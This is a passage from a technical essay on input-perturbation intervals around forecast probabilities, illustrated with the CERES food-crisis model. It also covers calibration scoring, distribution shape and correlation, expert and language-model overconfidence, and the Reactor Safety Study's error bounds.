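As Pedersen acknowledges, this score is not evidence of skill, because he knew about these events when he set the weights and chose only severe, well-documented crises. A forecaster who gave every country a 99% chance of crisis would have scored 0.0001. The paper also lists a score of 0.2275 for a baseline that always forecasts 0.65. That figure is 0.65 × 0.35, the expected score if 65% of cases were crises. On these four events, the baseline would have scored 0.35² = 0.1225.

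Pedersen is otherwise frank about the intervals. Each published record labels its interval as an input-perturbation interval. He says the intervals underestimate the true uncertainty because the weights stay fixed and the noise is independent across inputs, although rainfall and vegetation tend to move together. When he separately changed all the weights at random by up to 20%, the alert level stayed the same in 39 of the 43 countries.

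If 20% is a fair range for the weights, their error adds little to the interval in the worked example. The standard deviation of the log-odds would rise from 1.04 to about 1.12, and the interval would widen from 0.50–0.97 to 0.47–0.97. This calculation leaves out any error in the model's structure.

Pedersen's plan for testing the sensitivity intervals treats them as prediction intervals, which the rest of the paper says they are not. In a protocol he published before any outcomes were known, he proposed to measure the "fraction outcomes in 90% interval" once there were 200 forecasts, with a target date of September 2026. More forecasts would not fix this test, because every outcome would still be 0 or 1.

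### What can be scored

A forecaster can replace the interval with one probability and score that. If the noise accurately reflects the uncertainty in the inputs, the chance of a crisis is the average of the model's probabilities over all the noisy runs. For the worked region, this average is about 0.81, lower than the original 0.85 because the noisy results, like the interval, are lopsided.

This average suits CERES because its developer chose the weights by hand. If someone had fitted the weights to past outcomes using equally noisy inputs, the probabilities would already allow for the noise, and averaging would count it twice.

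The Brier score suits a single probability because a forecaster does best by reporting what they believe. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

which is lowest when p equals q. The q(1 − q) part remains even for a perfect forecaster, since chance decides the rest. If 0.81 is right for a group of regions like the worked one, forecasting 0.85 raises the expected score only from 0.154 to 0.156. It would take about 400 independent forecasts for the observed share of crises to distinguish the two, using a gap of two standard errors.

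Scores need a comparison because some events are easy to forecast. Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*, trained several models on monthly data from 80 countries and tested them on held-out data. For districts that moved in or out of crisis during the period, their best model's three-month-ahead forecasts had a Brier score of 0.16 on IPC-type classifications and 0.14 on those of FEWS NET, an American famine warning network. These scores are far higher than CERES's 0.0066, but they come from many cases that include both outcomes.

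Machefer and colleagues also scored a persistence forecast, which assumed conditions would stay as they were. Their best model beat it on both systems. On FEWS NET data, another model beat it only in districts where conditions had changed. This comparison matters for CERES because many of its 43 countries have been in crisis for years, so a good score could mostly reflect the fact that crises last. Pedersen plans to compare CERES with the historical frequency of crises, which is a weaker baseline than persistence.

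A reliability diagram tests whether probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The analyst groups forecasts with similar probabilities and plots each group's average forecast against the share of its events that happened. With 50 independent forecasts near 0.8, chance alone could easily produce a share from 69% to 91%.

Small samples make these diagrams hard to read. *Candidacy and Trigger* (2026), a study of state collapse with 29 past cases, says that standard calibration methods need at least ten times as many cases, and it presents its results mainly as a ranking. In *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026), which predicts childhood anaemia, the calibration curves for Armenia were irregular, probably because the sample was small. *Information, incentives, and goals in election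 forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) discusses how hard it is to check the calibration of US presidential forecasts, which have the same problem.

Pedersen plans a reliability diagram after 500 forecasts, by March 2027. CERES makes 43 forecasts a week, so it produces 500 in 12 weeks, but they are far from independent because the IPC typically assesses a country every three to six months, and one assessment may determine the outcome of many weekly forecasts. Forty-three countries with two to four assessments each would give 86 to 172 separate results a year. The scoring rule may also cause a problem. It records a 1 if the IPC reports Phase 3 or worse within 30 days of the target date and a 0 otherwise. Taken literally, it counts a country with no new report in that window as having no crisis.

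The more severe forecasts will take much longer to check. Machefer and colleagues dropped emergencies (Phase 4 or worse) from their main analysis because they were too rare, making up fewer than 5% of cases in half of the test sets. Pedersen reports fewer than 15 documented famine declarations since 2010, so CERES's famine probabilities may go untested for decades.

The first Brier scores were due in June 2026, and Pedersen planned to submit a validation paper to *Nature Food* in the second half of the year. The paper does not appear to have come out by early December. CERES also has a public ledger for grading its forecasts as their target dates pass, so individual scores may appear there first.

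### What an interval around a probability is for

An interval that cannot contain the outcome may still be useful. A post on the forum LessWrong, *ranges of probabilities what are they for*, compares two people guessing the colour of the next ball from an urn. One has seen 6 red balls and 4 blue, the other 60 red and 40 blue. Both put the chance of red at 60%, but if the next ball is red, the first person's observed share of red rises to 64% and the second's to only 60.4%. On this view, a range around a probability shows how far it may move when new evidence arrives. CERES's interval shows how far the model's probability might move if someone measured the inputs better, but not how far it might move if someone improved the weights.

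In medicine, *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* argues that developers should publish such intervals, especially when they had too little data to build a stable model, but that doctors should not always pass them on to patients.

Whether an interval is too wide depends on the decision. Doctors typically use a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years as the threshold for prescribing statins. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* points out that an interval from 30% to 95% may be acceptable because all of it is above the threshold, while a much narrower one from 5% to 30% may not be.

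CERES issues its highest alert when the probability of Phase 4 or worse reaches 50%, or when three or more kinds of data are abnormal at once. The region in the worked example has a probability of 46%, just below the threshold, with an interval from 14% to 82%. CERES also caps this probability at 70% of the probability of Phase 3 or worse. The cap would lower the upper end of the interval to 70% or less, but the interval would still include 50%. Better data on the region could change its alert level, so an aid agency might check the inputs before relying on the lower alert.

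## How the interval changes with the scale, shape and correlation of the perturbations

The worked region's interval for Phase 4 or worse, 14% to 82%, is so wide because the developer of CERES set σ at 0.15. In a nearly linear model, doubling every σ doubles the standard deviation of the forecast and therefore the width of the interval. With the same equation and data, the household forecast is 910 ± 61 kilowatt-hours when the standard deviations are 30 degree days and 2 cents, 910 ± 123 when they are 60 degree days and 4 cents, and 910 ± 31 when they are 15 degree days and 1 cent.

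### Scale

The effect of changing one input's σ alone depends on that input's share of the variance. Differentiating the variance formula shows that, for independent inputs, a 1% increase in σᵢ widens the interval by about Sᵢ%, where Sᵢ, the first-order index, is that share. In the household example, degree days supply 93% of the variance, so a 10% error in their σ changes the width by about 9%. The same error in the σ for price changes it by less than 1%. Doubling σ for degree days alone widens the interval to ±120, while doubling it for price alone widens it only to ±68.

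It therefore makes sense to spend the most effort on choosing σ for the dominant input. In Phillips's test of six time constants, about 95% of the variance came from the time workers take to move between jobs, so the spread of his results depended almost entirely on the distribution he had guessed for that time constant.

CERES uses the same σ for all its scores. The table repeats the calculation for the worked region's probability of Phase 3 or worse, which has log-odds of 1.71, using independent noise and no cut-off at 0 or 1.

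| σ | Width in log-odds | 90% interval for the probability | Width in probability | Average probability over the noisy runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.14 | 0.76 to 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 0.64 to 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| 0.15 | 3.43 | 0.50 to 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| 0.20 | 4.57 | 0.36 to 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 5.71 | 0.24 to 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 11.42 | 0.02 to 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

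CERES sometimes uses the 0.25 row, because Pedersen raises σ from 0.15 to 0.25 for any country with fewer than three of the six kinds of data in a given week. If a country had three kinds and lost one, its interval could widen from 0.50–0.97 to 0.24–0.99 even if its scores did not change.

The interval in log-odds grows in proportion to σ, but the interval for the probability must stay between 0 and 1. One unit of log-odds moves a probability by only about 0.03 at 0.97 and 0.01 at 0.99, so extra noise hardly moves the upper end once it passes 0.97. The lower end keeps falling until it is close to zero, and then the interval stops widening. A forecaster who used σ = 0.50 and one who used σ = 5 would report almost the same interval.

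If the forecaster reports the average of the noisy runs, σ affects the point forecast as well as the interval. In the last column, this average moves from 0.85 towards 0.5 as σ grows, which can change the Brier score.

### The σ at which a conclusion changes

Instead of defending one value of σ, an analyst can work out how large it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose the conclusion is that the probability lies above or below some threshold, and let t be that threshold in log-odds. The 90% interval reaches the threshold when

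σ* = |L − t| / (1.645 × √Σwᵢ²),

where L is the forecast in log-odds and the wᵢ are the weights. For the worked region and a threshold of one half, t is 0 and σ* = 1.71 / (1.645 × 6.94) = 0.150.

The σ the developer chose is about where the lower end of the interval crosses 0.5. At σ = 0.14 the lower end is 0.53, so a crisis is more likely than not across the whole interval. At σ = 0.16 it is 0.47, so the interval includes probabilities below one half. The match looks like a coincidence, since the example was meant to illustrate the weights, but it means the conclusion depends on the second decimal place of a hand-chosen number.

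The conclusion about the alert level is far more sensitive to errors in the scores. The region's 46% chance of Phase 4 or worse is only 0.175 in log-odds below the 50% threshold for the highest alert, so the upper end of the interval reaches that threshold at σ = 0.016, about a tenth of the chosen value.

The same formula applies to the four past crises that Pedersen used as a check. CERES put the probability of Phase 4 or worse at 74% for Somalia in 2011, 68% for South Sudan in 2017, 59% for Tigray in 2022 and 53% for Yemen in 2021. (Somalia's figure is above the 70% cap described earlier, so it is presumably uncapped.) With the published weights, the lower ends of the intervals reach 50% at σ = 0.096, 0.069, 0.032 and 0.012, in the same order. At σ = 0.15, all four intervals would have included 50%, although CERES gave each crisis its highest alert and each was an emergency or famine.

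In Pedersen's own robustness test, 100 random changes of up to 20% in the weights left 39 of the 43 alert levels the same. Most countries' alert levels are therefore stable under changes of that size, but the test did not include larger ones.

Some of the stability also comes from the alert rule. If two kinds of data are abnormal, the alert is at least the middle level, and if three are, it is the highest, whatever the weights. Pedersen does not report how many of the 39 countries had two or more abnormal kinds of data.

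The worked region would probably have been among the four that changed. Moving the intercept for Phase 4 from −3.80 to −3.62, a change of 5%, would be enough to raise its alert. If all the weights and the intercept varied by up to 20%, more than a third of the draws would raise it. The test would be more useful if it widened the range until alerts began to change and reported the range at which each country's alert first changed. It would also be more useful if it covered the noise in the inputs. For the worked region at σ = 0.15, that noise moves the log-odds of Phase 4 about twice as much as the changes in the weights do (a standard deviation of 1.01 against 0.53), but Pedersen does not say how often it changes an alert.

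### Shape

Changing the shape of a distribution while keeping its standard deviation the same often has little effect on a 90% interval, but the effect grows towards the extremes. The table shows this for a forecast that depends on one input, with a standard deviation of 1. Student's t is a bell-shaped curve with more extreme values than the normal distribution.

| Shape of the noise | 90% interval | 99% interval |
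|---|---|---|
| Uniform | ±1.56 | ±1.71 |
| Normal | ±1.64 | ±2.58 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | ±1.36 | ±3.37 |

The noise with the most extreme values gives the narrowest 90% interval, because a few very large errors account for much of the standard deviation and the rest are small. When a forecast depends on many independent inputs of similar importance, the total error is close to normal whatever the shape of the noise in each input, so the intervals differ less.

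Shape matters more when the forecaster knows only a range. In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) describes a problem he posed to a mailing list of risk analysts. He asked what can be said about A × B when A is between 0.2 and 0.4, B is between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing else is known about them.

About two-thirds of the 55 people who replied used interval arithmetic. They multiplied the two lowest values together and the two highest together, which gives a range of 0.06 to 0.20. Almost a third preferred a probabilistic method, and most of them proposed Monte Carlo sampling with a uniform distribution for each input, which makes every value in its range equally likely.

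The Monte Carlo answer is narrower. If A and B are uniform and independent, the chance that their product is below z is

P(AB ≤ z) = 25 × [z ln(z / 0.06) − z + 0.06]

for z between 0.06 and 0.10. This reaches 5% at z = 0.076. A similar calculation at the other end gives a 95th percentile of 0.172. The 90% interval is therefore 0.076 to 0.172, about 30% narrower than the range from interval arithmetic.

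Nothing in the problem justifies the extra precision. If A and B are uniform and independent, their product is rarely near 0.20, because both must be near their highest values. But the problem also allows A to always be 0.4 and B to always be 0.5. Or each could be at either end of its range half the time, independently of the other. The product would then be 0.06, 0.10, 0.12 or 0.20 with equal probability, and the 90% interval would be the full range.

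Treating all values as equally likely when only a range is known is called the principle of insufficient reason, and it goes back to Laplace. Later theorists defended a more general version, which chooses the distribution that adds the least information to what is known. Ferson accepts that this may be reasonable for describing beliefs about a single fixed number. He objects to it in risk analysis because analysts read the results as frequencies, and extreme values may occur far more often than a uniform distribution implies. The objection also applies to forecast intervals, because their coverage is a frequency.

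In another of Ferson's problems, A is between 0.2 and 0.3, and B has a log-normal distribution with a median of 5 and a standard deviation equal to 20% of its mean. Monte Carlo sampling with a uniform A gives about a 15% chance that A × B is below 1. If A is 0.2, the product is below 1 whenever B is below its median, so the chance is 50%. If A is 0.3, the chance is about 2%.

Interval arithmetic, like a pair of scenarios, gives a range that grows quickly as inputs are added and has no probability attached. In the worked region, suppose someone says that each of the eight scores could be wrong by "plus or minus 0.15". If this means a normal distribution with that standard deviation, the interval is 0.50 to 0.97. If it means a uniform distribution between those limits, the interval is 0.67 to 0.94. If it means only that the error cannot be larger, interval arithmetic gives 0.38 to 0.98. Readers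 therefore need to know the shape of the distribution as well as its σ or range.

### Correlation

Independent errors partly cancel, but shared errors do not. Suppose n inputs each add a standard deviation of s to the forecast, all in the same direction, and that every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the forecast is then

s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

If six inputs each add an error of spread s to the forecast, the spread of the total error is 2.4s when the errors are independent, 3.9s when each pair has a correlation of 0.3, and 6s when all the errors are the same. For the household, where heat and price push the forecast in opposite directions, a correlation of 0.5 between them would shrink the interval from ±61 to ±53.

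The composite score in CERES is a weighted average of six stress scores, so an error in the drought score, for example, also changes the composite. The earlier calculation left out this dependence because it treated the composite as a separate input with its own noise. To include it, the noise has to be added to the six scores instead. Each score's total weight is then its own weight plus its share of the composite times 5.80, the composite's weight.

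| Score | Share of composite | Own weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current IPC phase | 0.25 | 2.40 | 3.85 |
| Conflict | 0.20 | 1.20 | 2.36 |
| Drought | 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.06 |
| Access to food | 0.15 | 1.10 | 1.97 |
| Food prices | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.18 |
| Vegetation | 0.10 | none | 0.58 |

The worked region does not quite match these shares. If all six kinds of data were available, a phase score of 0.50 and zeros elsewhere would give a composite of 0.125, not 0.45. The next table therefore keeps the log-odds at 1.71 and changes only the noise. Except in the first row, it also keeps the two scores that measure agreement between signals fixed.

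| Assumption about the errors (σ = 0.15) | Standard deviation of log-odds | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise in all eight scores, as before | 1.04 | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| Independent noise in the six stress scores | 0.82 | 0.59 to 0.96 |
| Drought and vegetation correlated at 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.58 to 0.96 |
| IPC phase and access to food also correlated at 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.53 to 0.97 |
| Every pair correlated at 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.43 to 0.98 |
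| One shared error in all six | 1.80 | 0.22 to 0.99 |

The interval in the second row is narrower than the original because averaging six scores cancels some of their noise. An average with these shares has a standard deviation of about 0.065, less than half the composite's 0.15 in the earlier calculation.

Pedersen gives the correlation of about 0.70 between drought and vegetation as one reason why CERES's intervals are too narrow, but including it widens the interval in log-odds by only 3%, because vegetation has such a small weight. The correlation between the IPC phase and access to food would matter much more. Pedersen treats this pair as related too, because he discounts both pairs when he counts independent signals, but he doesn't estimate its correlation, so the 0.70 in the table is taken from drought and vegetation. A correlation of only 0.1 between every pair of inputs would give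 a standard deviation of 0.97, almost the same as a correlation of 0.70 in these two pairs.

A more basic problem with using the 0.70 is that it measures the correlation between the drought and vegetation signals, while the perturbations represent measurement errors. Plants grow less when rain fails, so even accurate measurements of the two would be correlated. But a satellite's rainfall estimate can be wrong when its plant growth estimate is right, so the errors could be nearly independent.

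Errors in different inputs could also occur together. IPC assessments rely partly on household food surveys, so a survey that misses the worst-hit villages could make both the phase score and the food access score too low. Fighting could keep field teams out of an area and affect several kinds of data at once. Pedersen plans to replace the independent noise with draws based on the observed covariance of the signals, which measures how much they vary and how far they move together. That covariance would reflect real differences between countries and seasons as well as measurement error. Estimating the correlation of the errors alone requires comparing each source with more accurate data.

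### When the dependence is unknown

A single correlation may not be enough to describe how two inputs are related. In another of Ferson's problems, A and B are log-normal, with medians of 2 and 5. If they are independent, their product exceeds 14 in 6.5% of cases. The figure is about 13% if they rise and fall together perfectly, and almost zero if they move in exactly opposite directions.

But if nobody knows how the two are related, the answer could be anything from zero to 25%. It comes close to 25% when the highest quarter of A's values is paired in reverse order with the highest quarter of B's, so that the largest A goes with the smallest B in the group. Nearly every product in the group is then just above 14. Ordinary simulation software would not produce this case at any correlation from −1 to 1. Ferson also points out that two quantities can have a correlation of zero without being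 independent, so even a measured correlation does not determine the chance of an extreme result.

Such pairings may be rare in practice, and a forecaster who knows something about the inputs can often rule them out. The bounds matter most for forecasts of rare, costly events, because a small change in the dependence between inputs can double the probability of such an event.

### Snow models and the size of input errors

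In a model that runs over time, errors can also be correlated from one hour to the next. A thermometer in the sun may read too high all season, while a gust of wind disturbs a rain gauge for a minute. Raleigh, Lundquist and Clark (2015) tested how much this matters in *Exploring the impact of forcing error characteristics on physically based snow simulations*. They used a physical model of snow on the ground that takes six weather inputs every hour: air temperature, precipitation, wind speed, humidity, sunlight, and infrared radiation from the sky.

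They started with high-quality weather records from one year at each of four sites, in Alaska, the French Alps, Idaho and Colorado. Then they added artificial errors and ran the model 1.84 million times. The outputs were the peak amount of snow, the speed of melting, the date the snow disappeared, and the amount that turned directly into vapour. There were five sets of errors:

- biases, constant errors that lasted the whole season, at the size found in the field, with normal distributions (log-normal for precipitation)
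- the same biases plus random errors that changed every hour
- biases with the same ranges but uniform distributions
- the original biases, but with precipitation errors of only ±10%, typical of gauges in sheltered places
- biases no larger than the manufacturers' stated accuracy for the instruments

Random errors had little effect at three of the four sites, and the most important error was always a bias. Each output depends on weeks or months of weather, so random errors tend to cancel. For example, independent hourly errors of 10% change the total over 3,600 hours of equal input by about 0.17%, while a 10% bias changes it by 10%. In Alaska, where melting lasted less than ten days, the random errors had less time to cancel and mattered more.

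The uniform distributions gave wider ranges of results than the normal ones for every output, but the most important input was almost always the same. Raleigh and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of shape, but it was also a test of scale, because they fitted both distributions into the same range. For sunlight, with a range of ±100 watts per square metre, the 75th percentile was +50 for the uniform distribution and +14 for the normal one. These percentiles imply standard deviations of about 58 and 21, so the uniform errors were typically almost three times as large. At one site, only about a third of the runs with uniform errors were usable, mostly because in the others the model produced so much snow that it never melted.

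The size of the errors had the greatest effect. With errors of the size found where wind moves the snow, precipitation was the most important input for peak snow, melting speed and disappearance date at all four sites. When the researchers cut the precipitation errors to ±10%, precipitation was not the most important input for any of the three at any site. With errors matching laboratory accuracy, infrared radiation was the most important input almost everywhere.

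The manufacturers' figure for precipitation was ±3%, but the researchers had already had to adjust the precipitation records by 10% to 60% to match the observed snow. A forecaster who took σ from the instrument's manual would therefore have added far too little noise to the input that mattered most in the field. The researchers assumed that the errors in the six inputs were independent, though they note that a thermometer that reads too high may make the humidity reading too low.

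### Which inputs matter under other distributions

The snow study shows that input distributions affect the results of a sensitivity analysis as well as the interval. This matters to anyone who uses those results to decide which input to measure better or which factor to change. Paleari and Confalonieri (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis of a sensitivity analysis*, studied this effect with WARM, a model of rice growth. Plant breeders use such models to choose which traits to improve. Each trait is a parameter with a range of plausible values taken from published measurements.

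Paleari and Confalonieri produced many versions of each parameter's distribution by leaving out some of the published values in turn, as if different researchers had read different papers, and ran a full sensitivity analysis for each version. The two most important parameters swapped places in 22% of cases, although parameter rankings in WARM, the model they used, usually change little. Most of the effect came from parameters that affect yield non-linearly or interact with others.

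*Comparison of sensitivity analysis techniques*, an earlier study of the same model by Confalonieri, Bellocchi and colleagues, found the rankings substantially stable across different methods and settings for calculating them. That is only weak evidence about the effect of the choice of distributions. *Tailoring parameter distributions to specific germplasm*, by Paleari, Movedi and colleagues, used distributions suited to particular groups of rice varieties, and one trait, the efficiency with which the plant turns sunlight into growth, moved from fourth place to first. The best values for the traits changed less than the rankings did.

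Repeating an analysis for many input distributions takes many model runs. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, developed a method that needs no new runs for Sobol' indices, the family of measures that includes the first-order index. The method divides the possible input values into boxes that each contain at least 50 existing runs, and calculates whether making each box more likely would raise or lower an index. It then changes the probabilities of all the boxes in the way that moves the index most, and reweights the runs to match. The analyst limits the size of the change so that the new estimates don't become too noisy.

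The simplest test used the equation y = 1.5x₁ + 1.25x₂ + x₃, with independent uniform inputs. The sensitivity indices, which measure each input's importance, are 0.47 for x₁, 0.32 for x₂ and 0.21 for x₃. One change of distribution lowered all three indices but kept their relative sizes, while another reduced the importance of x₁ and raised that of the other two. In a model of air convection with six uncertain numbers, the same two stayed the most important, but which of them came first was uncertain. One of the starting values hardly mattered under any of the changes.

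A second version of the convection test shows how such a method can give false reassurance. When Hart and Gremaud gave one starting value a lopsided distribution, their method produced almost no change in the indices. It had never split the boxes along that variable, so every box included values with very low probability, which kept the allowed changes tiny. Splitting the boxes more finely produced larger changes.

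The method also cannot put probability outside the original range, because there are no runs there to reweight. It would not have found the error at Yucca Mountain, which lay far outside the modellers' range. A follow-up, *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018), varies each input's distribution separately. Hart and Gremaud explain in their 2020 presentation, *Robustness of Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, that varying them separately works better with many inputs, but that changing the joint distribution is useful when an analyst has assumed the inputs are independent and worries that they are not.

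### Several plausible distributions

An analyst may find several distributions that all seem reasonable. *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Mixtures* (Borgonovo, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of handling this. The analyst can repeat the analysis under each distribution and see whether the conclusions agree, or give each distribution a weight and sample from the mixture.

For the worked region, suppose σ could be 0.05, 0.15 or 0.25. Separately, these values give intervals of 0.76–0.91, 0.50–0.97 and 0.24–0.99, so the claim that a crisis is more likely than not holds clearly at σ = 0.05, barely at 0.15 and not at 0.25. If the three values are equally likely and each run uses one σ for all the scores, the mixture gives an interval of 0.43–0.98. This is wider than the interval for σ = 0.15 because the runs with large σ supply most of the extreme results.

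The mixture produces a single interval, but it hides the disagreement, and choosing its weights requires another judgement. It also makes the inputs dependent even if they are independent under each σ. A large error in one score suggests that the run used σ = 0.25, which makes large errors in the other scores more likely. The errors are still uncorrelated, as in Ferson's warning, so an analyst who checked only correlations would miss the dependence.

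## Choosing the scale by judgement

A forecaster with no record of past errors usually takes σ from the accuracy of an instrument, the past variability of the input, a range stated by an expert, or a convention such as ±10% or ±20%. None of these directly measures the relevant error, which is the difference between the value the forecaster gave the model and the value it should have been given.

Instrument accuracy is how closely a device measures what is in front of it, which may differ from what the forecast needs. Suppose a forecaster takes cooling degree days for the household equation from an airport thermometer accurate to 0.5°F, but the house is in a part of the city that is 2°F hotter. Over a hot 31-day month, the thermometer's error can change the total by at most 15.5 degree days, or 19 kilowatt-hours. The difference in location adds 62 degree days, or 74 kilowatt-hours, and the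 thermometer's stated accuracy does not include it. CERES has a similar problem because it uses satellite measurements of vegetation as a stand-in for food, and even a perfect image would not show that soldiers had taken the harvest.

Past variability is how much an input has moved from one period to another. It is the right scale if the forecaster enters the long-run average. For example, if July degree days have a standard deviation of 30 around their average, the forecaster's errors will have the same standard deviation. Past variability is too large a scale for an input the forecaster already knows, such as the price on a fixed tariff, and too small if the past was unusually calm. Twenty years of regulated electricity prices are a poor guide to how much prices will vary in the first year after deregulation.

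A conventional scale isn't based on information about the input, and its effect can depend on the units. A 10% change in a temperature of 20°C is 2°C, but the same temperature is 68°F, and 10% of that is 6.8°F, or 3.8°C. A percentage also adds no noise to an input of zero. In the worked CERES region, where six scores are zero, setting σ at 20% of each score would give an interval for Phase 3 or worse of 0.68 to 0.93, compared with 0.50 to 0.97 at a fixed σ of 0.15. The conflict score would get no noise, although it might be zero only because nobody had reported the fighting. The main advantage of a convention is that a forecaster who always uses 10% can't adjust it to make a particular result look more precise.

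### Ranges that people state

An expert can allow for things that no instrument records, such as the stolen harvest. But people tend to state ranges that are too narrow. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa demonstrated this in experiments, mostly with Harvard students, that they wrote up in 1969. Participants gave their 1st, 25th, 50th, 75th and 99th percentiles for quantities such as annual egg production in the United States.

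The true value fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles people gave only about a third of the time, instead of half, and outside their 1st and 99th percentiles more than 40% of the time, instead of 2%. If the errors were normal, the middle ranges were about 1.6 times too narrow and the outer ranges almost three times too narrow, so widening both by the factor that corrected the middle ranges would leave the outer ones too narrow. Alpert and Raiffa then showed people their results and tested them again. The outer ranges improved but still missed about one answer in five.

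Experts in their own field may do better than students guessing about eggs. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and his colleagues built a database of expert judgements from real risk studies, on subjects from reactor safety to volcanoes. It grew to 521 experts and about 67,000 probability distributions. Each expert typically gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every quantity. Some questions are used only for calibration, and the analysts know the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts do not.

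Cooke's score measures how surprising an expert's results would be if the percentiles were right. The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Call these shares pᵢ, and let sᵢ be the shares that the expert actually got on N questions. The analyst calculates

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares diverge. If the expert is well calibrated, this number approximately follows a known distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). The score is the probability of getting a number at least as large.

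Suppose an expert answers ten questions and the true value falls below the expert's range three times, above it twice, and inside it five times (two below the median and three above). The sum is 10.6 and the score is 0.014, so a well-calibrated expert would rarely do so badly. An expert who missed only once on each side, with the other eight values split evenly around the median, would score 0.83.

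In a later set of 33 studies, about 70% of 320 experts failed, scoring below 0.05. Most panels had at least one expert who passed, so Cooke's method gives more weight to the experts who score well. Passing such a short test is weak evidence of good calibration, because an expert whose 90% ranges contain only 80% of outcomes would usually pass with ten questions.

Weather forecasters are a well-known exception to overconfidence. They make similar forecasts every day and soon learn whether they were right. Most people who choose σ for a forecasting model never find out how large the input error was.

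### Ranges that language models state

A forecaster can also ask a language model for a range. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, tested 11 models on 1,000 questions with numerical answers, such as the size of the world's silver shortage in 2025. They generated the questions from news articles, and the answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. In the main test, each model could search about 320,000 news articles before giving a 90% interval.

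None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage at 79.1%, then Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, 61.5%. If the errors were normally distributed, Gemini's intervals would have needed to be about 1.3 times as wide to reach 90%, and DeepSeek's about 1.9 times. Newer models generally did better than earlier ones from the same company, so models released since may come closer to 90%.

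Coverage fell as the answers grew larger. Most models' intervals covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. The models gave wider intervals, relative to the answer, when the intervals' midpoints were further off, so the widths contained some information about difficulty.

Coverage also depended on the wording of the request. When Qin and Andriushchenko did not specify a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 74% to 67%. Anyone who asks for "a plausible range" and treats it as a 90% interval will therefore add too little noise. Asking for 95% instead of 90% widened the intervals, but coverage fell further short of the requested level than it did at 90%.

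Some of the questions may be easier than real forecasts. One was how many deaths from the Air India crash of June 2025 had been confirmed by October. The death toll was in the news within weeks, so a model that could search the articles mainly had to find it. If many questions were like this, coverage on real forecasts could be lower than these figures suggest.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), one of the first large risk assessments, relied on hand-chosen ranges. It estimated how likely a nuclear reactor was to have a serious accident. No commercial reactor had had a core melt, so the study traced the sequences of failures that could lead to one, estimated the probability of each failure, and combined the probabilities.

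This calculation used a long list of failure rates for pumps, valves, switches and other parts. The team explained its method in the NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975). For each part, they collected figures from the armed forces, NASA, general industry and nuclear plants, and chose a range that covered about 90% of the values. People with experience of reliability work and plant operation judged how much weight to give each figure. The team treated the ends of the range as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a log-normal distribution, and rounded those ends to values such as 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. Most ranges spanned a factor of 10 to 100.

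For an emergency diesel generator, the range for failing to start was 1% to 10% of attempts. If these are the 5th and 95th percentiles of a log-normal distribution, the median is the square root of their product, √(0.01 × 0.1) = 3.2%, and each end is a factor of 3.16 from it. The perturbation scale is the standard deviation of the logarithm, ln(3.16)/1.645 = 0.70.

The team then combined the ranges by Monte Carlo propagation. Suppose a plant loses its backup power only if both of its two diesels fail to start. If the draws for the two diesels are independent, the median chance that both fail is 0.1%, and the 90% range runs from 0.02% to 0.5%, a factor of about 5 on either side of the median. The calculation for a whole reactor is the same, but with many more parts and combinations.

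The team argued that such rough ranges were good enough because the study needed only the right order of magnitude. They also found that a range covering 85% or 95% of the values, instead of 90%, made little difference. For the diesel, either error would change σ by about 15%.

But the spread of the collected figures mostly measures how much the sources disagree, and the sources could all be unsuitable in the same way. A Navy diesel in routine service may fail less often than one that has to start during a reactor accident. The team had little nuclear data. It based its averages on one year of reports from 17 plants, which contained 303 relevant failures, and noted that better nuclear data could have narrowed the ranges.

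### The Lewis review

In 1977 the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group included past critics and defenders of the work. In the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U. S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the group could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they thought the error bounds were "greatly understated". The study gave its result an uncertainty of a factor of 5. The reviewers were sure this was too small but did not have time to calculate a better figure.

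One reason was that some distributions rested on only a few data points, and others on data from equipment outside the nuclear industry. The team had also studied only two reactors in detail, then applied the results to 98 others without adding uncertainty for the differences between reactors. One of the two had an automatic pump shutdown that many other reactors lacked, and it cut the calculated probability of a core melt after one type of failure by a factor of 10.

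Another reason was common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts at once. In the two-diesel example, suppose 5% of each diesel's failures come from something that stops both, such as contaminated fuel. At the median failure rate of 3.2%, this adds about 0.16% to the chance that both fail, raising the total from 0.10% to about 0.25%. A wider range for each diesel's failure rate would not account for this, because the calculation would still treat the two failures as independent.

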